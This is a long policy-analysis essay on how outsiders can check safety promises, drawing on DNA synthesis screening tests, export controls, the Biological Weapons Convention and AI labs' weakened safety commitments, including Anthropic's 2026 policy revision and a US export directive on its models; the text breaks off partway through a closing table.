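In 2023 a team at MIT led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, and fragments of the gene for the toxin ricin from some of them. Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate that the FBI had approved the test. The buyer used a pseudonym, had no publications in molecular biology, and gave the office address of a nonprofit with no laboratory.

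The team disguised the fragments but designed them so that any company following the US government's guidance would detect them. It then counted shipments and requests for proof of a legitimate purpose. Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) report in *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening* that 36 companies shipped fragments. These included 12 of the 13 IGSC members in the test, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *The Spanish flu killed 50 million people* (2024). Only one of the 36 asked for outside authorization. That company had noticed the ricin but shipped the influenza fragments without comment.

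The researchers told the companies privately and waited over 90 days before going public, following a custom from software security. They also ran a second test on eight US companies outside the consortium, several weeks after law enforcement was due to speak to them. This time the team didn't disguise the fragments, and all eight companies shipped them without asking for authorization or checking the buyer's identity.

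### Did the companies break their promise?

Several IGSC members told the team that they had detected the fragments and shipped them anyway, because each piece was legal and harmless by itself. US rules covered DNA that could produce the virus but not the separate pieces, and no company could see what the others had sold. The members also said they would lose customers if they delayed legal orders to ask questions.

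A shipment therefore doesn't show whether a company's screening failed or whether the company saw the warning and ignored it. Edison and colleagues acknowledge that their test could not tell which had happened in most cases. Genetic Literacy Project goes too far in concluding that only one company detected a hazard. An outsider would need the other companies' screening records, or at least honest answers from them, to learn what they had detected.

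People can also reasonably disagree about whether the members broke the protocol. They had agreed to supply "genes from regulated pathogens" only to genuine laboratories, and a fragment may not count as a gene. Their customer checks are harder to defend, since DNA from a pandemic virus was sent to an office with no laboratory.

IFP describes the test's method as "hotly debated". The researchers also had a stake in the outcome, because Esvelt co-founded SecureDNA, a free screening system that the paper recommends. And making a virus takes skilled work beyond buying the DNA. But none of this affects the count of shipments. A regulator would most want to know that nearly every company tested would sell the fragments to someone with no evident use for them.

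### Newer tests with unpublished results

The public has much less evidence about what companies do now. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening* describes a larger program for 2024 and 2025, supported by Sentinel Bio. The plan was to vary both the customers and the risk of the sequences, and to study how companies followed up. This design is better than MIT's because it can show whether companies scrutinize a suspicious customer more than a respectable one.

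IFP's strategy mentions three unpublished studies, one with EBRC and two from 2023 and 2024, which together support the view that the industry's screening is inadequate. Its writers also had a short fragment of the Ebola genome delivered to a shared office in 2025 "with zero questions". That was a single order, and for the other results readers have to trust people who fund the field and want the law to require screening.

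The writers kept the studies private partly to protect what they call strategic ambiguity. If attackers don't know which companies screen, they risk getting caught with every order. IFP compares this with LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Auto theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it, even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did. For the same reason, IFP opposes public lists of companies that screen, though such lists help honest buyers. But the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published one, the *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers*, so that researchers could find approved suppliers.

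The argument for ambiguity justifies withholding names and methods, but the testers could probably publish the overall share of companies that passed. The argument is even weaker for AI labs' defender programs. If a lab keeps water utilities waiting for three months, publishing the delay would help an attacker very little and give the lab a good reason to hurry.

### Screening becomes a condition of research money

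The US government spent years advising DNA companies on screening before it tied research funding to it. The White House's April 2024 framework required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed its rules. Funding agencies were to apply this requirement from April 26, 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Customers* (2025).

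Suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids attested to their own compliance with screening rules, and no outside party signed their attestations. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* states in one sentence that the company complies, but doesn't describe how it screens. A contract clause used by Brookhaven National Laboratory accepted a statement on the supplier's website as an attestation.

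ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* records that President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework nine days after the condition was due to start. The replacement came on November 5, 2026, about 15 months late. Under the new policy, suppliers need certification, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the suppliers and their screening software. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that a violation can immediately end a researcher's funding and bar them from federal funding for up to five years. It can also count against the researcher's whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

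| Arrangement | Who must comply | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGSC protocol, 2009 | Member companies | The consortium, when a company joins | None in law |
| US framework, 2024 | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers | Suppliers vouch for themselves | Funding at risk in principle |
| US policy, 2026 | The same groups, with certified suppliers | NIST, using its own tests | Loss of funding, up to five years' exclusion |

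Money changed some companies' behavior even under the weak 2024 version. IFP's writers spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US grants. Edison and colleagues report a similar effect in France, without figures, where publicity in 2024 about a rule with criminal penalties led suppliers to adopt tools they had previously refused even for free. There is little evidence about what the suppliers then shipped, and IFP says some companies that claimed to screen still did it badly.

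The new policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and NIST's duties depend on funding that Congress may not provide. 王方 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the experts' reactions, quotes Esvelt, who welcomes the policy but finds some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins adds that the policy applies only to new DNA-printing machines, not those already in laboratories.

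Congress could extend screening to every supplier. A Senate bill, S. 3741, and a House bill, H.R. 10197, would both do some of this. The House bill dates from August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. They would have to reintroduce it because unfinished bills lapse in January. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and expects US buying rules to influence suppliers abroad too.

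### A treaty with declarations but no inspectors

Governments have made a much larger promise about biology with far less checking. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspection body. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information every year on topics such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They later added biodefense programs, past weapons programs and vaccine factories to the list.

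Fewer than half of the members filed a declaration in any given year until the early 2020s. A government that doesn't file may have something to hide, or it may just have a small health ministry and no spare staff. A completed declaration isn't much better evidence, because nobody visits the laboratories to check it. The Soviet Union helped to found the treaty and then ran an enormous secret weapons program in breach of it. Its declarations didn't reveal the program, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged only in 1992.

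In 1995 negotiators began work on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have added mandatory declarations, visits to facilities and investigations of suspected violations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that inspections would expose biodefense work and companies' secrets without catching a determined cheat, since the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. The talks collapsed, and the treaty still has no inspectors.

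That objection had some force for biology, where a weapons program can look like ordinary research. It is much weaker for a defense-first promise, which an auditor can mostly check from dates and amounts. But if labs only file voluntary annual reports on their defender programs, outsiders won't know what a missing report means or be able to verify one that arrives, as with the treaty's forms.

### What AI labs have offered in biology

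AI labs have supported biological defense, but none of the examples below is as concrete as Glasswing's access or credits. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory DNA screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Outsiders can easily check the signatures. But the letter calls on Congress to regulate DNA suppliers, so a lab can sign it without taking on any new duty. Edison and colleagues point out that developers of biological AI tools are openly assuming that better screening will be in place, which other companies have to provide.

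Some of the labs' technical work helps defenders more directly. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, describes how Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software missed them, then worked with the software's makers on fixes before publishing. This gave defenders a head start on one weakness, though not on a new model. Google DeepMind has built SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins so that DNA suppliers can recognize them. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* calls it a proof of concept. It could help with designs from models that use it, but an attacker would presumably choose a model that doesn't.

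In August 2025 OpenAI also offered vetted customers in biodefense and the life sciences a less restricted version of GPT-5, through a program much like its later one for cyber. An outsider would want to know how many researchers applied, how many were accepted and how long they waited. Neither this offer nor the other efforts included a minimum head start for defenders.

A head start of a few months would do less in biology than in software. Software companies can patch a flaw in weeks, while vaccines take much longer to develop and distribute. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate COVID-19 vaccine coverage, even though the global rollout was the fastest ever. Screening is also slow to improve. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) warn in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that AI agents may already make many screening methods inadequate without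 further patches, and link to a report on pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI launched that model in September 2026, 13 months before the new US screening policy takes full effect.

For biology, a lab might do better to promise to fund defenses and to tie model release to how well they work. IFP wants 90% of DNA suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030. A lab could pay for such tests and promise to keep its strongest biological safeguards on until suppliers reach a stated pass rate. But the lab doesn't control the suppliers, so careless ones could delay useful research for years.

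### Trial applications to a defender program

In cybersecurity, the nearest equivalent of MIT's test would be a round of trial applications. A university could recruit 40 real organizations that qualify for a lab's program, including small hospitals, water utilities and volunteer software projects. Each would apply under its own name and record when it applied, when it got an answer, when it first used the model and how much it had to pay. Those admitted would then run the same set of defensive tasks, such as finding a known flaw in a test program and writing a patch.

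The university could compare the results with the lab's published terms, such as Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier. If 30 of the 40 applicants got access within two days, the share for similar applicants would probably be between 60% and 86%, assuming the 40 were a fair sample. Comparing pairs of similar applicants would reveal more. If a hospital in Ohio got access in two days and a comparable one in Nairobi was still waiting after two months, the lab would need to explain the difference.

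A second group should be applicants the lab ought to turn down, because a program that approved everyone within two days would do very well on the first test. This part is closest to MIT's experiment and is harder to arrange. Both big labs check identities, so testers would need false documents, which could break the law as well as the lab's terms. Esvelt's team had the FBI's approval. Here the testers would probably need the agreement of a few senior people at the lab, who would have to keep the test secret from the staff reviewing applications.

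Trial applications would work less well than trial orders in some respects. MIT placed orders with 38 companies, so none of them saw a pattern. A university testing one lab would send it 40 applications, and the lab might notice and treat them unusually well, so the university should spread them over several months, among many genuine ones. Results would also be harder to score. A DNA company either ships an order or doesn't, but a model may help with a task one day and refuse it the next, so each organization would have to repeat the tasks.

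A refusal may not break any promise, because both companies keep wide discretion over who gets access. Even so, the test would show how a program treats defenders in practice, as MIT's test did for DNA buyers.

The biggest limitation is that outsiders can apply only once they know a program exists. By then, the early partners may have had the model for weeks, as they had with Mythos Preview. Outsiders could measure the next head start only if the lab enrolled some of the test organizations in advance and let them publish the date their access began.

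## What do export controls show about checking who gets a dangerous technology?

Governments have checked buyers' promises for decades, and unlike a university placing trial orders, they can send an official to visit the buyer. These visits catch some lies, but they cover very few sales and are better at showing where a machine is than what it does. Export controls can also hinder defenders, as they did after 2013 and again in June 2026.

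### Licenses, statements and visits

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. It has up to four chances to check a buyer's claims.

| Stage | What happens | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| License application | The exporter tells BIS what it wants to sell, to whom and for what use | Whether the sale is acceptable as described |
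| End-user statement | The buyer signs a promise about use and resale | Who is responsible if the promise is false |
| Pre-license check | An official visits the buyer before BIS decides | Whether the buyer exists and plausibly needs the item |
| Post-shipment verification | An official visits after delivery | Whether the item is there that day, apparently in the agreed use |

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how the bureau (BIS) checks buyers. Staff pick a risky shipment, notify the foreign government or the company, and send an officer, who recommends one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the buyer is following the rules, and "unfavorable" means the officer found signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because nobody could find the company.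 Of 676 checks linked to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. BIS had chosen these shipments as risky, so the results are a poor guide to buyers in general.

The advance notice is a weakness because a buyer with a week's warning can borrow back a machine it has resold. But the unverified rating is worth copying. When Wang and colleagues scored AI companies on their White House commitments, a zero could mean either a broken promise or a lack of public evidence. BIS distinguishes these cases and still acts on the second by putting unverified buyers on a watch list.

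The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 of them came before a licensing decision. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar 2025, so roughly one application in 565 led to a visit before a decision.

Export control officers posted abroad did about 88% of the checks. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) lists 11 such officers in 2025, while Axios (2025) gives 12. Each officer therefore averaged around 140 visits a year, or nearly three a week, often in several countries. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, wanted 30 officers. For fiscal 2027 BIS asked for 40 more, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

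Export checks are sparsest for the destinations that most worry the US government. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that in fiscal 2024 BIS selected 174 shipments to China and Hong Kong for a visit, out of nearly 1.8 million exports. That is about one in 10,000, though most of those exports were presumably harmless goods that needed no license.

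Of the 642 visits that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong over five years, 99 were still open in its tracking system, and officers had not carried out 23 of those. In other cases, an officer had made the visit but nobody had rated the result, so BIS left 13 sets of suspect buyers off its watch list. Managers learned of these problems from the auditors. An outsider who counted approved visits would have overstated how many took place.

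Buyers seem to cooperate more with checks when refusing has consequences. In October 2022, the US government announced that it would start restricting a company's purchases if the company's government blocked a check for 60 days. Approved checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 the next year. The end of China's COVID-19 restrictions probably helped too.

### Where the chips went

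AI chips are the hardest current test of end-user promises. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers to China through front companies in Southeast Asia. For comparison, BIS's whole enforcement arm had $87 million in fiscal 2025. Peters (2026), who runs it, told Congress in February that its resources were "spread thin" and that the maximum civil fine was too low to deter violators. That maximum is twice the value of the sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher.

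Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. He said this ten months before the indictment, so it is weak evidence of what Nvidia believes now.

A chip maker can check its customer honestly and still lose track of the chips two or three sales later. Some critics blame the government. In a July letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren criticized BIS for adding no one to its main trade blacklist since October 2025. BIS points to about $324 million in penalties in 2025, far more than the year before.

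A chip may stay where the buyer promised and still be used by someone else over the internet. An officer who checks serial numbers in a Malaysian data center can confirm that the chip is there but not who is renting it. Congress is considering a bill that would let BIS regulate remote access, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

An AI lab can check on the users of a closed model more easily than a chip maker can check on its buyers. The model stays on servers the lab controls or rents, so the lab can see each request, compare it with what the defender said it would do, and cut off access the same day. A defender could still share its login or resell the model's output, but the lab should know more about its users than a chip maker does. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can check on users no better than a chip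 maker can, and perhaps less well.

### The no-undercut rule

A strict seller may achieve nothing if the buyer can buy from someone else. The Australia Group, in which more than 40 governments coordinate controls on materials and equipment for chemical and biological weapons, has a rule to prevent this. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar rule for nuclear technology.

Suppose a company in one member country wants to sell a $10 million fermenter to a laboratory that may be making weapons, and its government refuses to allow the sale. Without the rule, the laboratory orders from a second country whose officials don't know about the refusal. The first country has lost $10 million in exports and the laboratory still has its fermenter, so the first government will be tempted to approve the next such sale.

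Under the no-undercut rule, a government that refuses a sale notifies the other members, and any other member must consult it before approving essentially the same sale. If the consulting government accepts the reasons for the refusal, neither country gets the money and the refusal stops the sale. It can still approve the sale after consulting, but it can't claim it didn't know about the refusal, and it has to expect other members to approve sales that it refuses. The rule therefore reduces the reward for being less strict, and removes it when members accept each other's refusals.

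The Australia Group's no-undercut rule applies only to the same agent, or similar equipment, going to the same recipient, so a buyer can try again through a front company. Sellers outside the group, including those in China, can still undercut it. The denial notices are confidential, so outsiders can't count how often one member overrides another. The system also depends on officials attending the meetings, and in her letter on the Senate Banking Committee website, Warren asked whether BIS was still sending anyone.

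### Could AI labs do the same?

The simplest equivalent would cover applicants to defender programs. If Anthropic refused a security firm access to its middle tier because the firm seemed to be a front for criminals, OpenAI would learn of the refusal and ask Anthropic why before giving the firm access to OpenAI's exploit-writing model. The labs would need to agree on which of their tiers match. They would also need to separate refusals based on suspicion from those based on missing paperwork, so that a new firm without certified testers doesn't end up on a list of suspected attackers. Since only a few labs have the strongest models, one mistake could shut an honest defender out of all of them, so entries should expire and applicants should be able to appeal.

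A neutral body would probably have to keep the list, because labs that exchanged hashes of applicants' names could work out the names by guessing. It could also publish figures that the export groups don't: how many refusals labs had shared, how many led to a consultation, and how many of those applicants another lab then accepted.

Governments can agree to refuse a buyer, but in the US and the EU, the same agreement between competing companies can be an illegal boycott, even if the motive is good. It is safer for labs to share facts about suspected misuse, without discussing prices or plans, and for each to decide alone whether to refuse a customer. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to be a problem, but they had in mind technical data such as malware signatures, and a list of rejected customers is more sensitive.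 Labs could ask the Justice Department for its view before starting.

A no-undercut rule for release dates would do more to protect defenders' head starts, but it would be much harder to justify. A lab holding back a dangerous model would tell its rivals, and they would consult it before releasing anything similar. Competitors who discuss launch dates look a lot like a cartel, so this version would probably need a government to run it or a law that permits it.

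### A control that caught the defenders

In December 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about 40 countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use goods, added a control aimed at spyware. Members wanted to stop companies from selling hacking tools to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" roughly as software that gets past a computer's defenses to take data or change how programs run. The control covered the systems used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software and the know-how for developing it, but not the software itself.

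But defenders exchange much the same know-how. A researcher who reports a serious flaw often explains how to exploit it and attaches code that does so. If the vendor's engineers are in another country, sending them the report could require an export license. When BIS proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, researchers and companies objected that attackers would ignore it while defenders waited for permission. Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licenses. In September, HP withdrew because of the licensing complications from sponsoring a contest in Tokyo where researchers demonstrate flaws so that vendors can fix them.

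The US government dropped its draft and returned to negotiations with the other members, with security researchers on its delegation. In December 2017 the members exempted know-how shared for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident. Both exemptions cover exchanges with the people responsible for fixing the problem. US rules with these exemptions took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original control.

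The exemptions work because they cover an activity rather than a technology, which can be identical for attackers and defenders. A similar exemption is harder to write for a model. An email to a vendor has one recipient and one purpose, but someone with an unrestricted model can use it both to repair a browser and to attack a bank. Any exemption for defenders' access to models therefore has to rely on vetting users and monitoring how they use the models.

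### The directive of June 12

The order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026 was an export control. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic employees in the US. The law firm Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented. The Commerce Department had never treated a model itself as controlled technology, and had long advised that using software remotely was not an export. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

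BIS had published its 2015 draft and invited comments. This time there was no draft, and the government did not publish the order or its reasons, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out. At first the public had to rely mainly on Anthropic's account and on press reports.

The ban also covered cyber defenders at partner organizations abroad, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Anthropic had only just invited many of them:

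- The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, learned that it would not get access after all, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Two American companies, Cisco and Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview, and it was unclear how Anthropic was deciding who could.
- Samsung, SK hynix, SK Telecom and a South Korean government agency had reportedly joined Glasswing on June 2. They were not yet actively using the model, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*, so they lost time rather than work in progress.

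In a June 26 letter, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the Mythos 5 restriction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). The exemption covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It included their foreign employees, but not organizations abroad. On June 30, 18 days after the order, a third letter removed the license requirement for both models (Cyber Security News, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

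ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, did not get access to Mythos 5 until about September. It still did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

### Judging a promise that a government has blocked

If a binding order stops a lab from giving defenders a model, it seems fair not to count those days as a breach, because a lab shouldn't have to break the law to keep its promise. But defenders still went without the model, so any count of their head start should exclude those days.

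A lab could abuse this excuse, so it should cover government orders but not requests. In the same month, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, as Wingrove and Metz report. OpenAI could in principle have refused, so it should answer for that choice in a way that Anthropic needn't answer for following the June 12 order. According to Bove, Politico reported that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

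An outsider should also ask whether the lab stopped more than it had to. The order covered foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off Americans too. That was reasonable for Fable 5, which had hundreds of millions of users and no nationality check. It was less clearly reasonable for Mythos 5, because Anthropic might have been able to ask a vetted American utility to restrict the model to US citizens. Still, many large partners employ foreign engineers, and the government had to exempt those employees explicitly before access could resume.

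ENISA's case shows how hard it can be to assign blame for a delay. The agency waited about three months, but the order was in force for only 18 of those days. Techzine attributes much of the delay to negotiations over the scope of access, which had begun in late May. But on June 30 Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over partners abroad, so officials may have continued to influence the decision without a formal order. An auditor would need to read the correspondence to know whether Anthropic, ENISA or the US government was responsible.

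The rewritten version of Anthropic's June promise gives defenders a head start of at least 75 days and lets a developer suspend access when a government orders it to. It should also extend the head start by the length of the suspension. If an order on day 30 locked defenders out for 18 days, general release would move from day 75 to day 93. Without the extension, the lab could release the model on schedule to everyone, including attackers, even though defenders had lost almost a quarter of their head start. A lab might reasonably object that a government could then delay a release indefinitely by barring a few foreign partners. The promise could therefore cap the extension at, say, 30 days, and require the lab to publish how many defenders were still locked out at release.

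## Why have safety promises weakened when rivals moved faster?

A lab that delays a release so defenders can prepare can lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and the delay protects few people if the rival's model is just as dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI have both cited rivals' behavior when loosening their safety commitments. But some promises weakened for other reasons, and in 2026 OpenAI slowed down twice while other labs carried on.

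### Two labs and 75 days

Suppose labs A and B have equally capable models that could help attackers. Each lab can either give defenders access to its model 75 days before everyone else or release it to everyone immediately. The invented scores below combine each lab's profits with its share of the harm from attacks, and higher is better.

| | B waits | B releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A 6, B 6 | A 1, B 8 |
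| A releases at once | A 8, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |

The labs face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. Both would rather wait together than release together, but each does better by releasing, whatever the other does. If B waits, A scores 8 by releasing and 6 by waiting. If B releases, A scores 3 by releasing and 1 by waiting. The same is true for B, so both release and score 3 each instead of 6.

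A penalty of more than 2 points for breaking the promise makes waiting the better choice for a lab, whatever its rival does. But labs will allow for the chance that they won't be caught, so if outsiders catch only half of all breaches, the penalty has to be more than 4 points.

Visibility matters only if B can react, since A still scores 8 by releasing first if B just watches. Suppose B promises to wait only as long as A does (a matching clause). If A releases and B follows 15 days later, A has the market to itself for a fifth of the 75-day period and scores 8 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4, which is less than the 6 it would score by waiting. If B needs 60 days to react, A scores 7, which is better than waiting. A breaks even if B takes 45 days.

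Matching clauses have weaknesses. A lab can see a rival's public release, but it probably can't see a private deal with a large customer or tell how good the rival's safeguards are. A third lab that has promised nothing can also prompt the others to release. When information is poor, the outcome depends heavily on the default. Two labs will both wait if each holds back until it sees the other release, but neither will if each first needs proof that the other is waiting.

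### OpenAI's missing compute

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised this work computing power amounting to "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Ten months later OpenAI disbanded the team. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it never got close to 20%, and managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Tech Brew, citing a New Yorker report, says the team got about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

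Even so, it is hard to prove that OpenAI broke the promise as written. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' policies, points out that OpenAI never said how to measure or verify the compute. The phrase "secured to date" also based the amount on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it would shrink as a share of the company's total as it bought more chips.

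OpenAI disbanded the team with three of the four years left, which makes the generous interpretation hard to believe. It may have spent the compute on alignment elsewhere in the company, but it doesn't appear to have published figures showing this.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, so there is no official explanation to assess. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote after resigning that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", which fits with competitive pressure. But rivals were probably only part of the cause. Several of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the OpenAI board's failed attempt to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which deprived the team of its most powerful supporter. Another said the shortage had existed from the start.

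### A clause about rivals, and some missing reports

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety rules to account for competition, announcing in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* that if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements".

OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that severe harm would not become meaningfully more likely as a result, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective". The announcement doesn't specify the comparison. Presumably OpenAI meant more protective than the rival's safeguards, in which case its own could still be weakened considerably.

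This clause is better than it sounds, though Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. OpenAI has to keep its requirements until it has confirmed that a rival has moved, and it has to tell the public if it then adjusts them. It doesn't appear to have announced any adjustment so far. The main weakness is that OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

Briefly's *OpenAI just gave itself wiggle room on safety* quotes a former employee who noticed that, after the same update, OpenAI no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, meaning models trained further for a particular use. OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes.

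OpenAI also promised in that update to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release". The same week, it launched GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. That may be fair, but the promise is weak if the company decides which models count as frontier. The Decoder also cites reports from the time that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

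At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies agreed to publish policies on severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, METR counted only twelve published policies, so at least four of the original sixteen were about ten months late. Some may have abandoned the promise, while others may have stopped building models that needed a policy. OpenAI kept the promise and published a progress update just before the Paris summit (OpenAI, 2025).

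### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

The biggest change came on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. The original version relied on if-then commitments. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, describes the central one as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In 2024 Anthropic restated this as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

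Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) drops that promise. It separates the protections the company plans regardless of what its rivals do from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. The company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the more ambitious protections.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

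- Tests of dangerous capabilities had proved ambiguous. In biology, models passed most of the quick tests, which no longer showed that the risk was low but didn't show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that stronger models were out before they finished.
- Governments had been slow to act on safety and were giving priority to competitiveness.
- One company might find some of the protections for future models impossible to provide alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

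In the policy itself, Anthropic also makes the argument from the payoff table, that if one developer paused while others pressed ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise in anticipation. It was blunter with Business Insider, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

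Anthropic replaced the old promise with two clauses that depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay a dangerous model "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors with similar models can show that they have contained the risk, it will at least match their protections, and delay if necessary. Neither clause requires a delay if the race is close and one competitor with a similar model can't show that it has contained the risk.

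Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies. Its clauses require proof about rivals before it has any duty to delay, so a lack of information favors release. OpenAI's 2025 clause has the safer default because OpenAI needs proof before it can relax its requirements.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers consider Anthropic's commitments broken. In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute argues that all the labs "succumb to the incentives" and that they created the race by resisting regulation. In Anthropic's defense, it had always called the policy a living document, and it published its reasons for the change. But a promise to pause gives little assurance if the company can withdraw it before pausing becomes expensive.

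Anthropic did add some new duties, including risk reports every three to six months and outside review of some of those reports. These duties have been useful; in May, for example, METR publicly challenged part of one report. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but calls them "not hard commitments".

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay in the newsletter AI Futures Notes, reports that Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on February 24, the day the new policy took effect. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic changed the policy to accommodate Mythos, and a rewrite of that size presumably took months. Outsiders would still want to know whether the old policy would have required anything for Mythos that the new one didn't.

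### A window that shrank before anyone signed

The US executive order on AI security got weaker before it took effect. President Trump was due to sign a draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The draft would have let developers give the government up to 90 days with a new model before other trusted partners got it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days, which a managing director at the lobbying firm BGR called "a minor win for the tech industry".

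The government lost time for testing, but it is less clear that defenders lost anything. The government's window comes before the partners' access, so a 90-day window could have kept defenders waiting three months. Defenders care more about the time between their own access and general release, and the order sets no minimum for that.

Outsiders will also struggle to check which models the order covers, because the benchmarks used to decide this are classified and the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision.

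### Five ways a promise decays

A company can weaken a promise without saying so. The table lists five ways this happens and how outsiders can notice.

| Form | Example | How to detect it | Who reported the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | List every "will" and "must" in the old version and look for each in the new one | GovAI, journalists, bloggers |
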